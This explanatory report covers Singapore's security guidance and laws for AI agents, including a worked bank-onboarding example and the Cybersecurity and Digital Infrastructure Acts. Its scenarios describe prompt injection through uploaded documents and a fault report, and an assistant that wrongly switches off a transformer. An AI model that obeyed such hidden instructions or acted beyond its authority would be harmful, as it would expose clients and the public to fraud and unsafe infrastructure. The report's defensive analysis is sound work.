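| Planning and design | Decides how much the agent may do alone, maps its workflow and lists the access that each task requires | Taking access away is difficult once other work depends on it |
| Development | Checks models and tools from suppliers, hardens the system and separates the agent's environment from others | One compromised tool can feed false information into many tasks |
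| Deployment | Grants narrow access rights, validates inputs and outputs, and chooses the actions that need a person's approval | An agent can cause harm through systems that work exactly as designed |
| Operations and maintenance | Logs and monitors the agent's actions as well as its answers, and reassesses the risks after significant changes | A new tool can make a previously harmless weakness dangerous |
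| End of life | Cancels the agent's credentials and deletes its memory along with other data | A forgotten account may still open other systems |

The last row applies the Guidelines' advice on secure disposal to the things an agent has and a simple model lacks.

### Opening a bank account

CSA illustrates the method with systems at different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection. In onboarding, a firm checks a new client before doing business with it, and financial firms already use agents to assemble the files. Onboarding is a good test of the method because much of the information comes from the client.

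An imaginary bank uses three AI agents to open accounts for companies. The first reads the documents that a company uploads, the second checks the company against official registers and sanctions lists and proposes a risk rating, and the third opens the account.

The bank first decides how much the agents may do alone. If they only prepare a file for an officer, a manipulated document leads to a bad draft. If they also open the account, the same document could give a money launderer a working account within minutes.

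The bank then draws a diagram of the workflow. It marks the uploaded documents and any web pages the checking agent reads as untrusted, and the official company register as more reliable. The most important actions are setting the risk rating and opening the account, and the data that most needs protection is the records of existing clients. When the bank traces the uploaded documents through the workflow, it finds that they can affect both actions, with no safeguard except the agents' own judgement.

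It can interrupt that path in several places. The agent that reads documents has no access to other systems and can only fill in a fixed form. Ordinary software compares the company's number and directors with the register. The checking agent can see this applicant's file but no other client's, so an attacker could extract little, and it starts each case with an empty memory. The third agent can open an account only after approval from outside the model.

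A person could give every approval, but only if there are few enough to review properly. An officer who has to approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. If the bank sends the officer only the riskiest tenth, the officer has 12 minutes for each. The bank should select those files using facts that ordinary software has verified, such as the country of registration, because an attacker would try to influence the agent's own rating.

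A good forgery will still deceive some officers, as it did before banks used agents. The bank can accept this risk or slow the process down. It keeps a log of each agent's actions so that it can find related accounts if it later discovers a fraud.

### What companies asked for

CSA accepted comments until 31 December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, wrote the day before the deadline. Its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) is mostly favourable. The chamber praised the draft's practical scenarios and welcomed confirmation that the document was not mandatory. Its criticisms were phrased as suggestions and requests for clarification.

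The chamber's most technical question was about taint tracing. It asked how companies should detect tainted information without building expensive new systems, how they should decide which sources to trust, and how important the technique was compared with other controls. Tracing is harder in a language model than in an ordinary program, where an engineer can follow a piece of data from one variable to the next. A language model mixes everything it reads, so any untrusted document may influence all of its output. An owner who treats all of that output as tainted will have to check many harmless actions, while one who relies on a filter will sometimes miss an attack. The chamber suggested using existing data classification schemes to draw the boundaries. That would save work, but most such schemes grade data by confidentiality, and a public web page can still be dangerous to an agent.

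The chamber also wanted CSA to explain what "adequate" human oversight means. The draft included a threat from OWASP called "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which people face more decisions than they can properly review. The chamber asked how much oversight irreversible decisions need, how people could supervise agents that act much faster than they do, and whether companies should regularly have specialists try to break into their systems. The meaning of "adequate" was its most important point, because a company can put a person in front of an approval button and call that oversight even if the person has no time to read what they are approving.

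The chamber wanted more precise guidance but also warned against "overly prescriptive mandates", and the two positions are in some tension. A precise definition of adequate oversight would soon function as a standard, even in a voluntary document. CSA could still have met most of the request by setting a minimum for irreversible actions, such as approval by someone with the time and authority to refuse.

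The chamber also asked for practical advice on personal data, preferably tied to existing cybersecurity certifications so that companies using agents would not face another set of requirements. It suggested a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This suited the government's approach, since Teo had said in October that AI Verify was in line with that standard.

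*Request for Comment Response* (2025), from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, strongly supports the decision to address agents through a supplement based on risk and the life cycle. CrowdStrike sells security software, so its support could be expected. Neither response shows how a small business without security staff would cope with the method.

Like the draft, the final text is voluntary, begins with a risk assessment, relies on workflow maps and uses practical examples. Of the chamber's requests, regular testing is the one it matches most clearly. According to Baker McKenzie, owners should reassess the risks periodically and after significant changes to the system. This serves the same purpose as the tests the chamber proposed, although a review on paper will find less than a specialist who tries to break in. On oversight, the firm advises that no single solution fits everyone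 and that organisations should consider whether their controls "remain adequate", which largely leaves the companies that asked for guidance to decide for themselves.

When CSA published the final text, it thanked its partners in industry, government and other countries but did not say which comments had led to changes, so it is hard to credit the chamber with any particular revision. The final version came almost eight months after the draft, which is slow for this technology, though quick for official guidance. Owners could use the draft in the meantime, however, and Teo's third objective, timely action, is a good argument for publishing early and revising later.

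### What remains unsolved

In the same week as Teo's speech, CSA and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published a discussion paper, *Securing Agentic AI* (2025). The paper has the same main title as the Addendum, but surveys the field rather than giving owners a set of controls. It describes conventional controls as "necessary but not sufficient" for agents and identifies open problems that need further investment. It concludes that turning broad ideas into practical safeguards will take coordinated technical, operational and policy work.

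CSA recommended controls while saying that the field still lacked a complete set of them. Access limits and separate environments reduce the damage from an attack even if nobody can reliably prevent a model from following malicious instructions. But applying every control in the Addendum does not guarantee that an agent is safe to use for any purpose. For some tasks, the sensible decision is still to deny the agent access to the system involved.

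Responsibility for securing agents is also unsettled. The paper calls it a shared task for developers, vendors, companies, users, regulators and researchers. Each controls something the others cannot, but when six groups share a task, each can easily expect another to do it. The problem is most obvious when a company rents a finished agent as an online service. Baker McKenzie notes that the Addendum's threat modelling can help such a company raise specific concerns with the vendor and ask for safeguards, or at least for information about the existing ones. A large bank may get answers that way, but a shop with five employees has little bargaining power.

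### How the governance framework fits in

IMDA launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May, a month before CSA completed the Addendum. While the Addendum is about attackers, the framework is about running an organisation that uses agents. It covers limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls and making sure users understand their responsibilities.

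In the bank's case, the framework would help managers decide whether an agent may reject an applicant, which manager is responsible for the decision and what staff need to know about the system. The Addendum would help the security team stop a doctored file from influencing the outcome. Both cover human approval and monitoring, so the two groups should plan those together. If they work separately, the managers may rely on an approval step that the security team knows is overloaded.

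The division is reasonable, but it leaves owners with a lot to read. A company securing one agent has the Guidelines, the Companion Guide, the Addendum and the framework to consider, and may also want to consult GovTech's list of risks. In October 2025 Teo hoped that such documents would eventually form a "governance stack that scales with AI capability and risk". Large companies can employ people to work out how the documents fit together, but smaller ones, which Teo said could gain from more automated operations, will need a quicker way to find what applies to them.

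## The Cybersecurity Act and the defence against AI-enabled attacks

CSA's guidance on AI is voluntary, while the Cybersecurity Act is compulsory, but only for a small number of organisations. The Act regulates their computers and has no separate category for AI. Parliament passed the *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) to protect CII, to put CSA in charge of preventing and responding to attacks, and to license companies that sell certain cybersecurity services.

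The Act lets the Commissioner of Cybersecurity designate a system as CII if an essential service, such as electricity or water, depends on it. The system's owner must then follow CSA's codes of practice, assess the risks at least once a year and commission an audit at least every two years. The owner must also report incidents that affect the CII or anything connected to it. Failing to report without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

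In May 2026 MDDI told Parliament that periodic audits "are not enough", because attackers exploit newly disclosed weaknesses ever more quickly, and that organisations need continuous monitoring. Around the same time, CSA wrote to the boards of all CII owners to ask for urgent security reviews. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) calls this an order, although it reports that the letters outlined expectations. CSA could issue a binding direction to an owner that ignored them.

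### What Parliament added in 2024

Puthucheary moved the amendment bill on 7 May 2024 on behalf of Teo, who was in the United States for talks linked to a UN working group on cybersecurity. Parliament passed the bill that day. In *Opening Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the 2nd Reading*, Puthucheary (2024) said the original Act assumed that an essential service owned its critical computers and kept them on its premises. Cloud computing had undermined that assumption. Attackers had also learned to reach their targets through suppliers. In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, for example, attackers hid a backdoor in routine updates to widely used network software.

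Teo spoke about new legislation at SICW that October. A year later, she brought part of the amendment into force through the Government Gazette's *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement) Notification 2025* (2025). The amendment widened the duties of CII owners and extended regulation to four new groups.

| Group | Whom the law covers | What they must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
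| CII owners | Owners of designated systems, now including virtual computers, and systems abroad if the owner is in Singapore | As before, plus certain incidents on their other systems and on suppliers' systems connected to the CII | In force since 31 October 2025 |
| Essential services that rely on someone else's CII | The service provider, but not the vendor that owns the system | Incidents affecting the vendor's system | In force since 31 October 2025 |
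| Systems of temporary cybersecurity concern | Owners of systems at high risk for a limited time, for example during an election or a vaccination campaign | Incidents affecting the system during that time | In force since 31 October 2025 |
| Entities of special cybersecurity interest | Organisations with sensitive data or important functions, possibly including universities | Breaches of their data and incidents with a significant impact on their operations | Apparently still not in force |
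| Major providers of foundational digital infrastructure | Large cloud and data centre companies that CSA designates | Incidents that disrupt the service in Singapore or significantly affect the provider's business there | Apparently still not in force |

The notice left out the sections on special-interest entities and digital infrastructure. Jacob, Poon and Choo (2026) still listed both as pending in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers. Even the parts in force needed further rules. According to the law firm WongPartnership, detailed regulations for essential services that rely on other companies' systems took effect only on 13 July 2026.

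The notice also omitted the section on civil penalties, which would let the Commissioner sue for a penalty with the Public Prosecutor's consent. Puthucheary had wanted this option because the law was adding many duties, and not every breach deserves a criminal trial. Without it, CSA still has to rely on criminal penalties. That probably makes the law more lenient in practice, since prosecuting a hospital over a late report would be drastic.

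CII owners now have only two hours to report some incidents. CSA's *Provisions in the Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act to Come Into Force* (2025) applies this deadline to suspected advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers, often backed by states, who hide in a network for a long time. The deadline also applies when an incident on one of the owner's unconnected systems disrupts the essential service. The two hours start when the owner becomes aware of the incident, which could be weeks after the break-in, since Teo has said that most operators of industrial systems can see little of what happens on them.

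### Cost and reach

Every member of Parliament who spoke supported the bill, but some worried that compliance would be expensive, particularly for small companies. In reply, Puthucheary (2024), in *Closing Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the 2nd Reading*, said the law covered "a known and finite set" of systems and organisations and placed no duties on businesses in general. CSA would also consider waiving parts of its codes for organisations in unusual circumstances.

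He argued that attacks are expensive too, citing reports that the average attack on an organisation with more than a thousand employees costs about S$71,000. This is a weak argument, because a company of that size could easily spend more than that on compliance. His better argument was that the failure of an essential service also harms people outside the company.

Members also asked how far the law could reach beyond the organisations it names. Louis Ng asked what the government could do about a vendor that owned a critical system. Puthucheary said the essential service must obtain legally binding commitments from the vendor, and that CSA could order the service to stop using the system if the vendor refused. Joan Pereira asked whether that was feasible. Puthucheary answered that if nothing on the market was secure enough, the service should build its own system.

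That answer suits a billing system better than an advanced AI model. A power company in Singapore cannot build a rival to the leading models, so it would have to use an open one or do without. CSA's order to stop would still protect the public, but the threat of it may not influence a large foreign developer, since one Singaporean customer hardly matters to a company that size.

Yip Hon Weng and Razwana Begum raised the problem of cloud providers based abroad. Under the amendment, a foreign provider that CSA designates must appoint someone in Singapore to accept official notices, but it only has to report incidents that affect its service or business there. Other members asked whether CSA had the staff for its larger role, and Puthucheary promised that the government would give it the resources. He cited the right to appeal against a designation and the secrecy rules that bind officials as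 safeguards against abuse.

AI hardly came up, and Puthucheary did not mention it in his opening speech. Sharael Taha asked about threats from machine learning and generative AI, and Puthucheary replied that CSA could make regulated organisations reduce their risks "regardless of the technologies used" by them or their attackers. He added that AI was still developing and that CSA would keep watching it.

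The reply is convincing on AI-enabled attacks. A power company has the same duty to protect its network whether a person or an AI agent is trying to break in, and Parliament does not have to amend the law for every new tool. CSA's choice of which systems to designate matters much more for the security of AI systems.

### The Digital Infrastructure Act

On 7 October 2026, Parliament passed a second law on cloud services and data centres. MDDI and IMDA had consulted on a draft in July, and MDDI introduced the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) on 8 September. Tan argued for it in Parliament because disruptions to these services can affect the whole economy. The digital economy made up 19.3 percent of Singapore's GDP in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). Members backed the bill but asked how it would affect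 competitiveness and sustainability, CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026) reports.

The law creates two licences, both issued by IMDA. A provider needs the first if the failure of its cloud or data centre service would probably disrupt many businesses. This licence requires the provider to keep the service secure and resilient, and it also applies to foreign providers that serve users in Singapore. Most operators of data centres with a capacity of at least 3 megawatts need the second, which mainly concerns their environmental impact.

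*Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres will need the security licence. IMDA will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore. Providing a major service without a licence is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to S$100,000 and a further S$10,000 for each day it continues after conviction.

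Zaidi (2026) reports in *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres* that mandatory baseline requirements will replace voluntary standards. The government wants to prevent a repeat of a 2023 outage that affected banking, payments and cash machines. It turned voluntary standards into law after that failure, and might do the same with its AI guidelines.

The new law takes effect on a date the minister appoints, and apparently has not started yet. It covers the same kinds of companies as the digital infrastructure part of the Cybersecurity Act, which may explain why the government never brought that part into force. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the two laws as complementary.

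### When the law reaches an AI system

Suppose a software company sells an AI assistant that reads fault reports, decides which repairs are urgent and sends out technicians. The assistant runs in a large data centre that will need both licences.

A shopping centre might use an AI assistant to look after its lifts. If someone hid an instruction in a fault report and the assistant marked a dangerous lift as safe, neither the shopping centre nor the software company would have to tell CSA, because the Cybersecurity Act covers neither of them. The data centre's licence wouldn't change this, because it requires the operator to keep the servers running and protect the data on them, and the operator has no control over how its customer's model responds to a hidden instruction.

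The national grid operator then buys the same assistant. If the electricity supply depends on it, CSA can designate the assistant as CII. An operator that runs its own copy, even on rented cloud servers, is responsible for it as the owner. If the software company runs it, the operator must get binding commitments from that company. In either case, the operator must report the hidden instruction as an incident, and CSA can require better safeguards.

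If the operator instead used the assistant only for advice, CSA might not designate it. An attack on the assistant could still be reportable if it exchanges data with a designated system. Whether the law applies therefore depends on an AI system's role and connections. This is sensible, since the same model can be trivial in one use and critical in another, but it means that most commercial AI is covered only by the voluntary Guidelines and Addendum.

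The law is least clear when there is no attacker. Suppose the assistant misreads a genuine report and switches off a healthy transformer, using access that the operator gave it. The Act defines a cybersecurity incident as an act carried out "without lawful authority". A lawyer could argue that the assistant exceeded its authority, or that it had permission and made a mistake. An operator in doubt would be wise to report it, but the Act should make clear whether reporting is required.

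The government keeps the list of CII secret to avoid advertising targets. That is a good reason, but the public cannot check which rules apply to a service or whether CSA oversees the AI behind it.

### The measures of October 2026

Tan told Parliament on 7 October that the risks of AI agents are "extensions of existing challenges", AsiaOne reports. He said the government was reviewing how to adapt its regulations to more autonomous systems and would keep reviewing its incident-reporting rules. Teo wrote in her reply on 6 October that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI and already used AI to find weaknesses in government systems and CII. Tan's description fits an agent that breaks into a network, which the existing law handles much like any other intruder, but it fits the transformer less well.

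The government announced its other measures at SICW the following week. On 13 October Shanmugam launched a new national cybersecurity strategy, saying there would be more attacks and that everyone had to improve their defences and ability to recover. He wanted Singapore to act earlier, at national scale and as fast as its attackers. The government will use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026).

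However, other people decide which models are available. The US had already barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models that year. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that Shanmugam himself compared the most advanced AI security tools to powerful weapons and said there was reason to be careful about who gets them. That is reasonable, but a foreign government could use the same argument to keep those tools from Singapore.

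The strategy also strengthens the National Cybersecurity Command Centre, which CSA set up in 2024 to detect threats and coordinate the response to major attacks. The centre is due to get a protective domain name service in 2027. A domain name service turns a website's name into the numerical address a computer needs, and a protective one blocks the connection if the site is known to spread malware or steal passwords. This should work against AI-written phishing, because the block depends on the link, not on how convincing the email is. It won't stop an attacker who uses a new domain that nobody has reported, or one who breaks in without sending anyone a link.

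On 14 October the government formed a task force on AI-enabled threats, and IMDA released the first version of a starter kit for testing agents, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The kit has four steps, starting with identifying the risks and designing tests for them. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* adds that Singapore will accredit outside companies that test AI. Accreditation could help small firms most, since they cannot easily judge whether a tester is competent.

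Teo said at SICW that governments cannot solve emerging cyber threats alone and need the private sector, according to *Governments alone cannot solve emerging cyber threats* (Ng, 2026). Singapore is developing an AI model with Google to detect attempted scams, two years after CSA and Google built a fraud filter for Android phones. The government is also launching a grant to help organisations prepare for quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption.

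The strategy commits the government, the starter kit is advice, and the scam detector is a joint project, so none of them obliges private companies to do anything. Companies' legal duties still come from the Cybersecurity Act, and will also come from the Digital Infrastructure Act once it takes effect.

### Requests to the AI companies

Shanmugam used the conference to meet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others. He asked them to give governments early warning and, when something goes wrong, to tell them immediately exactly what has happened. He said the companies showed "an attitude of cooperation" (CNA, *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*, 2026).

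If an AI agent broke into a Singaporean power company, the company might have two hours to tell CSA, while the agent's developer would have no deadline under the Cybersecurity Act, even though it might know far more about what the agent did. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already discovered.

Parliament could also set a deadline for developers by adapting its existing rules for foreign cloud providers, which provide for a local representative and a duty to report only what affects Singapore. Enforcement would be difficult. Shanmugam said that countries are "all now dependent on these major tech companies", and a company facing heavy penalties in a small market might withdraw its products. A short reporting duty that matched other countries' rules would be easy to follow and would give companies little reason to leave.

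Even a strict deadline would have solved only part of the Australian problem, because it would not have started until OpenAI noticed the breach. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the Australians, could have shortened the two months before that.
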